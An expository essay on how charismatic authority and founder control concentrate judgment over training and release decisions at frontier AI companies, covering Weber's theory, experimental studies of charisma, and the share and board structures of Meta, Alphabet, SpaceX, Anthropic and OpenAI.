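# Charismatic leadership and the concentration of judgment over frontier AI decisions

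## Charisma, formal office and the decisions at stake

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. A handful of founders and chief executives have great influence over when those companies train a new model, when they stop training it, and who can use it. Some of that influence comes from their job titles and some from their shares. The rest comes from a belief among employees, directors and investors that this particular person has better foresight than others. Sociologists call this charismatic authority. The concept fits AI companies imperfectly, but it helps explain how a company can have a board, written safety rules and a review committee and still do what one person thinks best.

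### The companies and the decisions

Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Moore (2026) quoted him in that role on 1 December in *The rate of change has really been astonishing*. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, and his sister Daniela Amodei is its president. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed ahead of a public share sale, lists both as co-founders. Demis Hassabis is chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's AI division. Constantin's *AI rivals Altman, Amodei, Hassabis head to G7 summit* (2026) places all three men on the guest list for a June meeting of heads of government. Mark Zuckerberg founded and runs Meta, where Alexandr Wang is chief AI officer, according to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026). Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and later founded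 a rival, xAI. Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia, which sells the chips most of these companies depend on, and left in November 2026 after 33 years. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang Resigns After 33 Years, As Interim CEO Steps In*, reported that the finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily.

Four decisions recur at the companies that train models:

1. Whether to start a training run, the long and expensive computation that produces a model, or to continue one that is already under way.
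2. Whether to let the company's own staff use a new model, often before anyone outside knows that it exists.
3. Whether to release it, to whom, and with what safeguards.
4. Whether to pause training, testing or sales after something worrying happens.

Measurement helps with all of these decisions but rarely settles them. Before a training run there is no model to test, so engineers extrapolate from smaller ones. Once the model exists, testers can prove that it can do something dangerous by getting it to do so. A failed attempt proves much less, because a longer attempt or better tools may succeed next month. Pausing is hard to evaluate because the lost time and sales are apparent at once, while nobody can count any accidents it prevents.

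Most of the leading companies publish a safety framework, a set of rules for assessing dangerous capabilities and deciding whether to train or release a model. Someone still has to decide whether an ambiguous result crosses the line. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were calling for AI companies to agree on limits to how capable their systems become, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Someone would also have to judge whether those safeguards were good enough, and much would depend on who that was.

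### Weber's account of charisma

The German sociologist Max Weber (1922) asked in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* why people obey orders. (The book is an English translation of part of *Economy and Society*, which appeared two years after his death.) He thought that habit, affection and self-interest all play a part, but that even together they do not reliably sustain an organization. People also need to believe that whoever gives the orders has a right to do so, and he identified three grounds for that belief.

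Obedience to authority rests on custom, rules or charisma. Under custom, people obey a chief or a king because their parents obeyed the previous one. Under rules, they obey an office, but only within its limits. A tax inspector, for example, can demand your accounts but can't give you orders unrelated to tax. Charisma comes from a Greek word for a gift of grace. Under charisma, people obey a person because they trust in that person's exceptional qualities.

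Weber defined charisma as a relation between a leader and followers, not as a personal trait like charm. It depends on how followers actually regard the leader, so a leader whom nobody recognizes has no charismatic authority, however gifted. Weber deliberately left out whether the followers are right. His examples include prophets, war heroes and Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism. He thought Smith might have been a sophisticated swindler, but on his definition even a fraud has charismatic authority if followers believe in him.

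A charismatic leader has to keep earning recognition. Followers want a sign, originally a miracle, and if the leader goes without success for long, and especially if the followers do not benefit, the authority tends to vanish. Weber gives the example of the Chinese emperor, who had to do public penance after floods and droughts and might even have to abdicate, since a true Son of Heaven would not have had such bad luck. The modern equivalent of a miracle is presumably a product that works or a company that grows. Such successes can increase a leader's authority whether or not the leader caused them. An article in The Conversation that applies this theory to technology founders notes that people often credited the founder when technology firms soared in value after the 2008 financial crisis. It also cites a 2002 warning by the Harvard sociologist Rakesh Khurana that adulation of "saviour"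 chief executives distracts from what everyone else contributed.

Charisma is unstable for another reason, which is that it has no rules. In the pure form there are no fixed areas of responsibility, no career ladder and no precedents, and the leader settles each case afresh. An organization cannot go on like that. The followers want it to continue, and the staff want secure positions and something like a normal family life, so Weber concluded that charisma in its pure form exists only at the beginning and then turns into custom, rules or a mixture. He called this change routinization: the conversion of a leader's personal authority into offices, rules and procedures that can outlast the leader. The pressure for it becomes obvious when the leader goes. Because the tie is personal, as Swatos, in *Routinization*, puts it in an encyclopedia entry on the term, charismatic authority "cannot directly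 survive the loss of the leader", and the group must find some orderly way to settle who commands next. (How companies have fared at that point is a matter for the section on succession.)

Not all of this applies to an AI company. The disciples Weber described had no salaries, hierarchy or technical training, and AI researchers have all three. Weber also warned that real cases almost never match his pure types, and that people may fake loyalty for advantage. An employee with valuable shares has a reason to back a successful chief executive whether or not they believe in him. But some people in these companies do treat one person's opinion as better evidence than their own, and believe that person has a special right to interpret the mission. Press coverage hints at this. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026), which summarizes a book by the journalist Kevin Roose, reports that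 Amodei used to give every new employee a copy of *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* and has compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction. This shows a leader giving recruits a story about why the work matters, but not how many of them defer to him, or on what.

### Office, ownership and deference

Discussions of powerful founders often conflate three sources of power. Office is the power that comes with a position, such as chief executive or director. Ownership is the power that comes with shares. Personal deference is other people's willingness to follow someone's judgment because it is that person's. The three are easiest to tell apart by how a person loses them. A board can quickly remove someone from office. Owners lose power when they sell their shares or when the company issues enough new shares to other people. Deference ends when people stop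 believing in the person, which a vote cannot make them do.

Huang's departure separates formal office from share ownership and charisma. NVIDIA announced that he had resigned as president, chief executive and board member, effective immediately, which ended every office he held there. The resignation does not in itself transfer any of his shares or change what NVIDIA's engineers think of his opinions.

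A company's board is a group of directors, usually elected by shareholders, who oversee the company and appoint a chief executive to run it. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose stated in its charter, the founding document that sets out the company's powers.

A public benefit corporation's stated purpose can leave much open, as Anthropic's does. Willison (2026) reviewed the versions of its charter filed in Delaware. In 2021, the purpose was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions, up to 2024, referred instead to the "long term benefit" of humanity. Either wording gives directors a reason to turn down profit but doesn't settle whether releasing a particular model in a particular month is responsible,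 so they need someone's judgment to decide.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, by the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), describes directors as having wide powers, while shareholders formally decide only specific matters such as mergers, changes to the charter and the election of directors. Founders can increase their control through special classes of shares, which are covered in the section on founder control.

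### How a committee can decide and one person settle it

A decision right is a written power to approve, delay or stop something, as distinct from the power to advise. Concentration of judgment means that the assessment of one person or a very small group settles a decision, regardless of who formally signs it.

Suppose a company's rules let a five-member committee, which does not include the founder, decide whether to release new models. On Friday, with a launch planned for Tuesday, the committee receives the results of three tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Two look reassuring and one is inconclusive. The founder drops in and explains that she saw the same pattern with the last two models, and that it came to nothing both times. Nobody else in the room has her track record. The committee votes to release the model, and the minutes record a unanimous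 decision by the proper body. Yet all five members would have voted against release if she had said that these results worried her.

Aghion and Tirole built a mathematical model of roughly this situation. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model a superior with the formal right and a subordinate without it each try to find out which option is best. If the superior finds out, she chooses for herself. If only the subordinate does, she approves his proposal, because she might otherwise pick something worse. If neither does, nothing happens. The superior's expected benefit is

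E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where E is the chance that the superior becomes informed, e is the chance that the subordinate does, B is the value to her of the option she likes best, α is the fraction of that value she gets on average when he chooses, and g(E) is the cost of the effort she puts into finding out.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the committee is the superior and the founder is the subordinate. If the committee has a 20% chance of working out the answer for itself and the founder has a 90% chance, the committee's own view prevails 20% of the time, the founder's prevails 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9), and nothing happens in the other 8%. The founder settles nearly three-quarters of the decisions without the formal right to make any of them. Whether this is bad for the committee depends on α, the share of what the committee wants that the founder's choices deliver.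 If α is 70%, the committee gets about 70% of the best possible value overall, before accounting for its own effort. If α is 30%, it gets about 42%. Deferring to someone who knows more and wants much the same thing is sensible, and this is the best general argument for letting strong leaders have their way.

In the model, superiors also lose control when they are overloaded or hurried. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. A committee that sees test results on Friday for a launch on Tuesday is in much the same position.

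The model is more reassuring than reality in two ways. First, in its main version, each side's favorite option always leaves the other better off than doing nothing. This rules out the case that worries critics of AI companies, in which the leader wants a release that turns out to be a disaster. Aghion and Tirole say the assumption is easy to relax, and without it, approving a proposal without knowing its effects can be worse than refusing it. Second, the superior defers only because she knows less, a problem that better information would help solve. A committee that admires its founder may defer even when it knows just as much, so more test results might not change its vote.

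Judgment can also become concentrated in someone who is not a celebrity. In his introduction to *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the American sociologist Talcott Parsons observed that when a board or committee of equals replaces a single chief, one member strongly tends to become first among them, or even the real chief. His example was the British cabinet, where the prime minister had come to overshadow the other members.

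### The case for a trusted founder

There is a serious argument that concentration of judgment can be a strength rather than a defect, because a trusted founder may be the only person able to hold a company to a mission that costs money.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors could value Anthropic's shares at less because the company has a duty to weigh humanity's interests against its shareholders'. If a chief executive hired from outside delays a profitable model because of an inconclusive test, she has to persuade a board that wants growth and can replace her. A founder whom the staff would follow out of the company can refuse to release the model, and a founder with enough votes can keep refusing for years. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety in the filing,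 and that its founders will largely run the company indefinitely. If he is right on both points, the filing understates that commitment to investors, and the founders would be responsible for honoring it.

Weber described pure charisma as a calling that looks down on ordinary moneymaking, though he added that this is often more an ideal than a fact. He attributed routinization partly to the staff's wish for secure incomes. Replacing a founder with procedures might therefore leave an organization unwilling to accept a loss that the founder would have accepted.

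A person with enough authority to hold a company to its mission also has enough to reinterpret it. Szilard is an awkward hero because, as VandeHei tells the story, he urged fellow physicists to keep the chain reaction secret, drafted the letter that launched the American bomb project, and then fought to restrain the bomb's use. VandeHei reads Amodei as a man who believes he must get there before reckless people do, and that belief can justify speeding up as easily as slowing down. Employees who trust such a leader will probably follow him either way, so the argument for the trusted founder works only if the founder's judgment is good and stays good. The argument also applies only while the founder is in charge, because a successor can inherit the title and the votes but will have to win the trust again.

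## What studies of charismatic leaders have found

The case for a trusted founder rests partly on claims that researchers can check. One is that people do more for a leader they find charismatic. Experiments support this fairly well, though mostly with simple tasks. Another is that charismatic chief executives run better companies. Studies disagree about this, and the most favorable ones rely on share prices, which partly reflect investors' opinions of the chief executive.

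### Measuring charisma

Weber described charisma as a relation between a leader and followers, so psychologists began by surveying followers. The best-known survey is the Multifactor Leadership Questionnaire, which came out of research the American psychologist Bernard Bass began in the 1980s. Followers rate how much a leader inspires them and serves as a role model. Researchers can then average the ratings and test whether they correlate with sales, profits or other outcomes.

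Followers usually know how well their organization is doing, and this can affect how they rate its leader. Suppose a company's sales double because its main competitor's factory burned down. Employees who fill in the questionnaire a month later will probably rate their boss as more charismatic than they would have before the fire. The researcher will find that charisma and sales go together, and may conclude that charisma raises sales, even though in this case the higher sales improved the ratings.

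People seem especially ready to make this mistake when they can't see why someone succeeded. In an experiment in *Managerial Mystique*, some managers had succeeded for visible reasons, such as long hours or hard-won skills, and others for no apparent reason. Participants were more inclined to credit the unexplained successes to foresight. Ratings of charisma can also change when the leader does nothing. In *Dying for Charisma*, by Steffens, Peters and colleagues, participants who were told that a scientist was dead rated the scientist as more charismatic than participants who were told the same scientist was alive.

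The alternative is to ignore opinions and count what a leader does. Antonakis, d'Adda and colleagues (2021), in *Just Words?*, use a list of twelve "charismatic leadership tactics". Nine are verbal:

- metaphors
- rhetorical questions
- stories and anecdotes
- contrasts
- lists of three
- expressions of moral conviction
- statements of what the group feels
- ambitious goals
- expressions of confidence that the group can reach them

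Three of the twelve charismatic tactics are gestures, facial expressions and an animated voice. "Please check these results carefully, because mistakes could hurt people" contains perhaps one of the twelve. "Would you drive your children over a bridge that nobody had inspected?" makes much the same request with a rhetorical question, a metaphor and much more moral force. Two trained coders can go through a transcript sentence by sentence and usually agree on which tactics it contains. More importantly, an experimenter can add tactics to a speech or remove them to test whether they have any effect.

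### Speeches and effort

In November 2013 Birmingham Children's Hospital in England needed about 30,000 fundraising letters put into envelopes. Antonakis and his co-authors hired temporary workers through an agency to do the job at home for a fixed wage of £28.40, and 106 of them attended an instruction session. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment. Each session ended with a five-minute talk from a professional actor about why the work mattered.

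People in some sessions heard a standard speech, which was already fairly good and used the tactics 16 times in 41 sentences. Others heard a speech with similar content and the same moral conviction that used them 44 times in 48 sentences. A third group heard the standard speech and could also earn 12 pence for every envelope beyond the 220th, about the most the researchers could offer without losing money on the extra letters.

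| | Standard speech | Charismatic speech | Standard speech plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes per worker | 230.9 | 271.2 | 277.7 |
| Cost per letter | £0.123 | £0.105 | £0.134 |
| Quality checks passed | 86% | 90% | 88% |

The charismatic speech raised output by about 17%, nearly as much as the bonus did, and added nothing to wages. The researchers found no measurable drop in quality, but they opened only three envelopes per worker. The statistical evidence is moderate. If each worker counts as a separate observation, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. But the workers heard the speech in only 15 groups, and people in the same group may have influenced one another. Allowing for that raises the figure to 5.6%, just over the conventional 5% limit.

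The same researchers then tried charismatic speeches in the laboratory, with weaker results. University students in Lausanne played a game in groups of four, over ten rounds. In each round every player received 20 points and chose how many to put into a common pool. Player i's payoff was

20 − cᵢ + 0.4 × (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄)

where cᵢ is that player's own contribution. A point in the pool earns the group 1.6 points but returns only 0.4 to the person who gave it up. Everyone does best if everyone contributes, and each player does better still by letting the others do it. Before the first round, an actor on video urged the players to contribute.

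In the first experiment, players gave an average of 7.9 points after no speech, 10.1 after a plain one and 11.2 after a charismatic one. The difference between the two speeches could easily have been due to chance. In the second, each contribution also sent money to a children's hospital, which the researchers expected to strengthen the effect of charisma. Players gave more than in the first experiment, but they gave hardly more after the charismatic speech (13.9 points) than after the plain one (13.6).

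The third experiment repeated the second, except that the students watched together, in silence, in front of a large television instead of alone in cubicles. Now the charismatic speech produced 16.1 points and the plain one 13.6, almost a fifth more for the charismatic speech. The gap was small in the first round and widened later, because contributions tended to fall more slowly in the groups that had heard the charismatic speech. Antonakis and his co-authors suggest that hearing such a speech together gives people a shared identity that helps them keep going.

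The economist Benjamin Hermalin has formally modeled a rival explanation, that sensible people may follow a charismatic leader partly because they expect less sensible people to do so. If that were the main reason, students who had watched the charismatic speech together should have expected larger contributions from one another at the start, but their first-round guesses were not significantly higher. The evidence that watching together matters is still tentative, because the researchers ran the second and third experiments months apart and the difference between the two effects is only marginally significant.

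Whether charisma works at a distance is also unsettled. In two experiments for a doctoral dissertation, Ernst found that the tactics improved people's performance when the leader was in the room but not when the leader appeared virtually. Antonakis and his co-authors found no effect when they added more of the tactics to participants' written appeals, but they mention later work in which a short charismatic text increased online workers' effort. A founder's speech to the whole staff in one hall may well do more than the same words in a memo, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

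The larger limitation for decisions about frontier AI is that all these tasks have a right answer. Stuffing more envelopes for a children's hospital is plainly good, and so is contributing to the pool. The workers did not have to decide whether the letters should go out. An AI company's staff have to work hard and also notice when the work should stop, and a speech that helps them work hard might not help them notice that, or might make it harder. Antonakis and his co-authors mention an earlier experiment, which d'Adda also worked on, where letting leaders communicate with their followers often led to more cheating.

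### Do followers stop thinking?

In July 2008 Jochen Menges, a German leadership researcher, went to hear Barack Obama speak to 200,000 people in Berlin. He felt moved and expected the people around him to look moved too, but he says in TED's *The dark side of charisma* (2017) that they "were just frozen".

He and his colleagues tested this in a set of studies with several hundred participants in Germany and Switzerland. In one, students wrote about either a charismatic leader or a leader in general, then watched a sad or happy film clip while a camera recorded their faces. Those who had written about a charismatic leader showed less emotion during both clips. In another, students imagined that they had spent months on an important project for a boss. The researchers described the boss as high or low in either charisma or personal warmth and attention. The students then learned that senior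 management either loved the project or had dropped it. Those with a charismatic boss reported holding back their feelings more, whether the news was good or bad. *The awestruck effect* (Menges, Kilduff and colleagues, 2015) reports no such effect for bosses who were warm and attentive.

Menges concludes that awestruck followers may endorse a leader's message with little scrutiny, because holding back emotion takes mental effort and leaves less for remembering and examining what the leader says. This is plausible, but it combines the new finding with older research on the drawbacks of suppressing emotion. The students in the two experiments didn't have to spot a flaw in anything the leader said. They were also reacting to a boss they had read about or remembered, and an employee who has sat through many meetings with a charismatic founder may be much less awestruck.

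A brain-imaging study, *The Power of Charisma* (2011) by Schjoedt and colleagues, seems to support the earlier findings. The researchers scanned Christians and non-religious people while they listened to prayers, and told them that some of the speakers had healing powers. When the Christians heard the supposed healers, activity fell in frontal parts of the brain used to control thoughts and understand other people. The bigger the fall, the more charismatic the listener later judged the speaker to be.

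The brain scans can't show that these listeners stopped thinking critically. The same regions are active during many kinds of thinking, and they may become less active when someone is relaxed, absorbed or not trying to solve a problem. The study also concerned believers listening to prayer, a setting in which few people set out to check facts, so it provides little evidence about how an engineer listens to a chief executive explaining a test result.

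A more direct approach is to put mistakes into a speech and test whether listeners notice them. In *The effect of charismatic leaders on followers' memory, error detection, persuasion*, Engelbert, van Elk and colleagues (2022) had trained actors deliver a speech in either a charismatic or a neutral style. They expected people to listen less carefully to the charismatic speaker. The 100 participants in the first experiment were no worse at detecting false information from the charismatic speaker, though they later recognized less of what the speaker had said. In the second experiment, with 140 participants, charisma did not make factual messages more persuasive or people more generous.

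Three years later, most of the same team studied how people respond when a leader contradicts himself. In *The influence of charismatic leadership on followers' attentional processes*, Engelbert, van Elk and colleagues (2025) showed videos of an actor talking about climate change to people who cared about the issue, then gave them written statements that fitted or contradicted his earlier views. In an online experiment with 1,729 people, participants spent longer reading the charismatic leader's statements, the opposite of what we would expect if charisma made people careless. One version of the analysis suggested that they slowed down most over the contradictions. Most of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed.

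Direct tests have found little support for the strong claim that charisma stops people from thinking critically. A weaker version could still be true. An experiment with 100 people can easily miss a modest effect, and the participants had no reason to fear or please the actor. An employee may see a flaw in a founder's reading of a safety test and still say nothing.

### Chief executives, pay and performance

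Researchers can't randomly assign charisma to chief executives, so studies of them rely on correlations. *CEO charisma, compensation, and firm performance* (Tosi, Misangyi and colleagues, 2004) studied a sample of Fortune 500 companies over ten years, using ratings of each chief executive's charisma from finance chiefs and heads of human resources. More charismatic executives were paid more. Overall, charisma was unrelated to any measure of firm performance, though in highly uncertain conditions it was associated with higher shareholder value.

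*Does CEO charisma matter?* (Agle, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2006) compared top managers' views of their chief executives with company performance before and afterwards. Managers saw their chief executives as more charismatic after their companies had done well. Companies whose chief executives seemed charismatic did not go on to do better, even in uncertain conditions. Studies that measure charisma after the results are known should therefore be treated with suspicion, because good results may make a leader seem more charismatic.

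Francis Flynn and Barry Staw reported in 2004 that charismatic leaders help companies attract outside investment. Shares of companies with charismatic leaders rose more than those of comparable companies, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in performance, and the effect was larger in hard economic times. In an experiment, a charismatic leader also made people more willing to invest in a struggling company.

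These results are compatible because a share price reflects investors' forecasts, and investors who admire a chief executive will forecast generously. When the future is especially uncertain, they have little other evidence, so the leader's personality should matter more. That would explain why charisma can be related to shareholder value, as Tosi and his co-authors found, without being related to profits.

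Research on securities analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy, supports this reading. Angelo Fanelli found that a chief executive's charisma influenced analysts' recommendations but did not make them more accurate, according to a University of Florida news release (*UF Research*, 2003). Tosi, his adviser, said in the release that analysts tended to overrate companies' future earnings. Fanelli, Misangyi and Tosi (2009) later quoted an analyst who in 1997 welcomed AT&T's new head as "the superstar CEO it needs". They described the evidence that charisma improves performance as equivocal.

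Investors' enthusiasm can have real effects, though, because a company that can sell shares at a high price can afford things its rivals cannot. An AI company has to buy vast amounts of computing power years before it knows what its models will earn. A founder who makes investors optimistic may therefore improve the company's chances, including its chances of paying for safety work, but the money raised can also fund a mistake.

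In *Superstar CEOs* (2009), Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate used awards from business magazines to study what happens after a chief executive becomes famous. People tend to win after an unusually good year, and the next year is usually more ordinary, so Malmendier and Tate compared the winners with chief executives who had looked about equally likely to win but didn't. The winners' companies went on to do worse, and the decline was worst where shareholders had weak rights. The winners were also paid more and spent more time sitting on other companies' boards and writing books.

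An award measures fame, which a dull executive can have and a charismatic one can lack, so this is only indirect evidence about charisma. But it fits a theoretical argument by Hermalin (2023), in *At the Helm, Kirk or Spock?*, that being more charismatic can lead people to work less hard on their followers' behalf. A board could in principle correct for this. Tosi was doubtful, and in the University of Florida's *UF Study* (2002), an earlier release, he said that directors who enjoy generous fees are reluctant to risk them by criticizing the chief executive. (How much bargaining power a superstar CEO has over a board comes up in the section on dismissal.)

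### Two attacks on the idea of charisma

The American organizational researcher James Meindl thought people greatly overuse leadership as an explanation. In 1985 he and two colleagues called this the "romance of leadership". Companies succeed or fail for many reasons, most of them hard to see, and a leader is a single visible person who can take the credit or the blame. People who read the researchers' short descriptions of a company put more weight on the leader when the results were extremely good or bad, although they had no more information about what the leader had done.

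Meindl was probably right about this, and it undermines a lot of praise for founders. But it doesn't show that leaders have no influence. The workers in Birmingham stuffed more envelopes after the better speech, even though they had never met the actor and had no past success to credit him with. Followers' belief is enough to give a leader charismatic authority in Weber's sense, even when the belief is mistaken, so Meindl's argument is a reason to worry about that authority.

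Daan van Knippenberg and Sim Sitkin criticized the concept of charismatic leadership in 2013. Many researchers had treated charisma as part of "transformational leadership", a bundle that also includes giving each follower personal attention. Menges found that followers held back their feelings with a charismatic boss but not with an attentive one, a difference that a single score for both would have hidden. Researchers had also defined charisma by its results. If a charismatic leader is defined as someone who inspires extraordinary effort, then finding that charismatic leaders inspire extraordinary effort only repeats the definition.

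The main reply was to change the definition. *Contagious charisma* quotes the one that Antonakis and other colleagues proposed in 2016, "values-based, symbolic, emotion-laden leader signaling". Researchers can count signals without knowing whether they worked, so this definition isn't circular. In the Birmingham experiment, three years earlier, the researchers had already counted the tactics in each speech separately from the envelopes that came back.

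However, the new definition can miss leaders whose judgment people trust, which is a serious limitation for this subject. A quiet engineer who uses no metaphors would score close to zero, even if her staff had trusted her judgment for twenty years. Weber would have said she had charismatic authority if they believed her gifts were exceptional. Today's best experiments measure a way of speaking, while the concern about AI companies is mostly about whose opinion people treat as settling a question.

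None of these studies took place at an AI company, so applying their findings to Altman, Amodei or Musk relies on analogy. The analogy is fairly good for investors, who face even more uncertainty about AI than they usually do about large companies. It is weaker for AI researchers, who understand the technology, know their leaders over years and may own valuable shares. One of these companies could fairly easily test whether its chief executive's opinion sways its safety staff by giving them all the same ambiguous test results, telling half of them what the chief executive thinks, and comparing the two groups' recommendations.

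## How founders keep control of AI companies

Founder control means a founder's lasting power over a company through votes, board seats or contracts, whatever share of the company the founder owns. Founders usually secure unusual voting rights early, while investors believe the company would be worth little without its founder. Admiration for a founder tends to fade when a company does badly, but these rights can last for decades, whether or not anyone still believes the founder is essential.

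### The arithmetic of votes

In a company with one class of shares, a founder needs more than half of them to win every shareholder vote alone. Few founders of large companies own that much, because they have sold shares to raise money. A dual-class company lets a founder keep control with a smaller stake by issuing two kinds of share with the same claim on profits. The founder's shares carry several votes each, often ten, and everyone else's carry one.

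Suppose the founder owns a fraction e of all the shares, and each of those shares carries k votes. The founder has ke votes for every 1 − e votes that other people have, so the founder's share of the total is

ke / (ke + 1 − e)

This is a majority whenever ke is greater than 1 − e, which rearranges to

e > 1 / (k + 1)

With one vote per share, the threshold is 50%. With ten it is 1/11, or 9.1%, and with twenty it is 4.8%.

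Meta shows how well this works. In early 2025 Mark Zuckerberg owned about 13.5% of the company, including nearly all of its ten-vote shares. The formula gives him 1.35 / (1.35 + 0.865), or about 61% of the votes, which matches the figure in that year's proxy statement (the document a company sends shareholders before they vote). His shares normally turn into one-vote shares when he sells them, so he could have sold about a third of his holding and kept a majority. He would also have kept it if Meta had instead issued new one-vote shares equal to nearly half its existing total.

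Shares with no votes at all lower the threshold further. If a fraction n of the equity has no vote, the founder needs only

e > (1 − n) / (k + 1)

When half of a company's equity is non-voting, a founder with ten votes per share can control the company with just over 4.5% of the equity. Google, now part of Alphabet, created a non-voting class of stock in 2014, which lets it pay employees in shares without weakening its founders' control.

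The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel studied the governing documents of dual-class companies in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019). At most of the companies, the controlling shareholder could go below 10% of the equity and keep control, and at a sizable fraction, the shareholder could go below 5%.

### Who elects the directors

Shareholders almost never vote on what an AI company does with its models, so their votes matter mostly for choosing directors. Anyone who can replace the directors can usually protect or remove the chief executive.

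| Company | Largest block of votes | Who elects and removes directors | Can they remove the chief executive against his will? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg, about 61% (2025) | Shareholders, so in effect Zuckerberg | Not in practice |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, about 52% together (end of 2024) | Shareholders, so in effect Page and Brin if they agree | Yes |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk, about 79% (before the merger with xAI) | Shareholders, so in effect Musk | Not in practice |
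| Anthropic | The seven co-founders' company, 50.1% of the general vote | Long-Term Benefit Trust for four seats, general vote for three | Yes on paper, if the Trust's four directors agree |
| OpenAI | No founder has a controlling block | OpenAI Foundation | Yes on paper |

Meta's directors have the usual legal power to dismiss a chief executive. If they dismissed Zuckerberg, he could vote them out and elect directors who would reappoint him. The directors know this, so he probably never has to threaten to do so.

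Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Alphabet's founders, kept control of the company when they stepped down as chief executive and president in 2019. They stayed on the board and kept their shares, which carry ten votes each. Sundar Pichai, who has run Alphabet since then, has no such protection, and neither does Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and sold it to Google in 2014. Hassabis may have more personal authority over AI researchers than anyone else at the company, but that authority doesn't let him elect directors.

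Musk merged xAI into SpaceX, his rocket company, in February 2026. According to ownership disclosures from before the merger, he held about 42% of SpaceX's equity and 79% of its votes. New shares will have changed both figures since, but his share of the votes was so far above half that SpaceX would have had to issue a very large number of one-vote shares to end his majority.

### Anthropic's founders and its Trust

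Unlike Zuckerberg, Anthropic's founders each had a modest stake. The seven of them had split their ownership about equally, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, so ordinary shares would have given them little say once the company went public.

Their solution was a share with a fixed percentage of the vote. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, sets out five classes of stock:

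- **Class A** has one vote per share and a claim on profits. It is the class the public can buy.
- **Class N** has the same claim on profits but almost no voting rights. Its holders are mostly business partners.
- **Class F** is a single share that belongs to the Founder LLC, a company whose initial members are the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits.
- **Class T** belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic. It lets them elect and remove a majority of the board.
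- **Class E** is for employees other than the co-founders. It votes only on certain limited matters.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that its public offering had closed, with investors buying 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each. None of those shares reduced the founders' percentage of the vote. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that new Class A shares cannot dilute Class F. By contrast, a founder with ten votes per share eventually loses the majority if the company sells enough new stock. Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic after the offering and Google held 13.4%, according to prospectus figures cited in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), but their Class N shares carry no general vote.

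Anthropic justified the arrangement by saying in a securities filing that the co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a repost of a Reuters story. This justification is close to Weber's idea of charismatic authority, since it bases the right to vote on the qualities of particular people. It also gives investors a reason to worry about key-person risk (the loss a company would suffer if a particular person left, died or became unable to work), because the company would be worse off without these seven people if they really are distinctly equipped.

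No single founder controls the Class F share. If a majority of the founders still at the company cannot agree how to use its votes, the votes generally follow those of the Class A holders, according to Popular AI. Dario Amodei therefore needs support from his co-founders, one of whom is his sister, to count on the 50.1%.

Even a united group of founders can elect only three of the seven directors. The Trust elects the other four, though Zinner notes that one of those seats has an extra approval requirement. In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) also compares the structure with that of the New York Times. The Ochs-Sulzberger family controls a class of stock that elects about 70% of that company's board, and public shareholders elect the rest. Anthropic also has two groups of voters elect its board, but trustees, rather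 than founders or their heirs, elect the majority.

The Trust's trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, so they could remove Amodei only through the company's directors. The four directors they had chosen could outvote the other three if all four wanted him to go. If those four refused, the trustees could replace them and try again.

This depends on the trustees filling their seats on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer who had gone through the company's charter, reports that one of the four was vacant in early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter in force before the offering, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, which presumably includes a vote on his own dismissal. On any other vote, the Trust's directors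 no longer had a majority because of the vacancy.

Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and they choose new trustees by majority vote. Zinner reports that one of the five positions was vacant when Anthropic filed the prospectus. Because nobody outside the Trust elects them, the trustees are protected from investors, but the original selection, which Anthropic's founders helped make, matters for a long time. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that the founders' role could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called relying on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

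The Trust can also be overridden. Under the charter that loops examined, other shareholders could not abolish the Trust's special stock without its consent, but loops suspected that the unpublished trust agreement had its own mechanism for dissolving the Trust. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. If he is right, staff loyalty matters formally as well as informally, because the founders would need employees' support to overrule the trustees. Employees might give that support if they think the founders understand the mission better than the trustees do.

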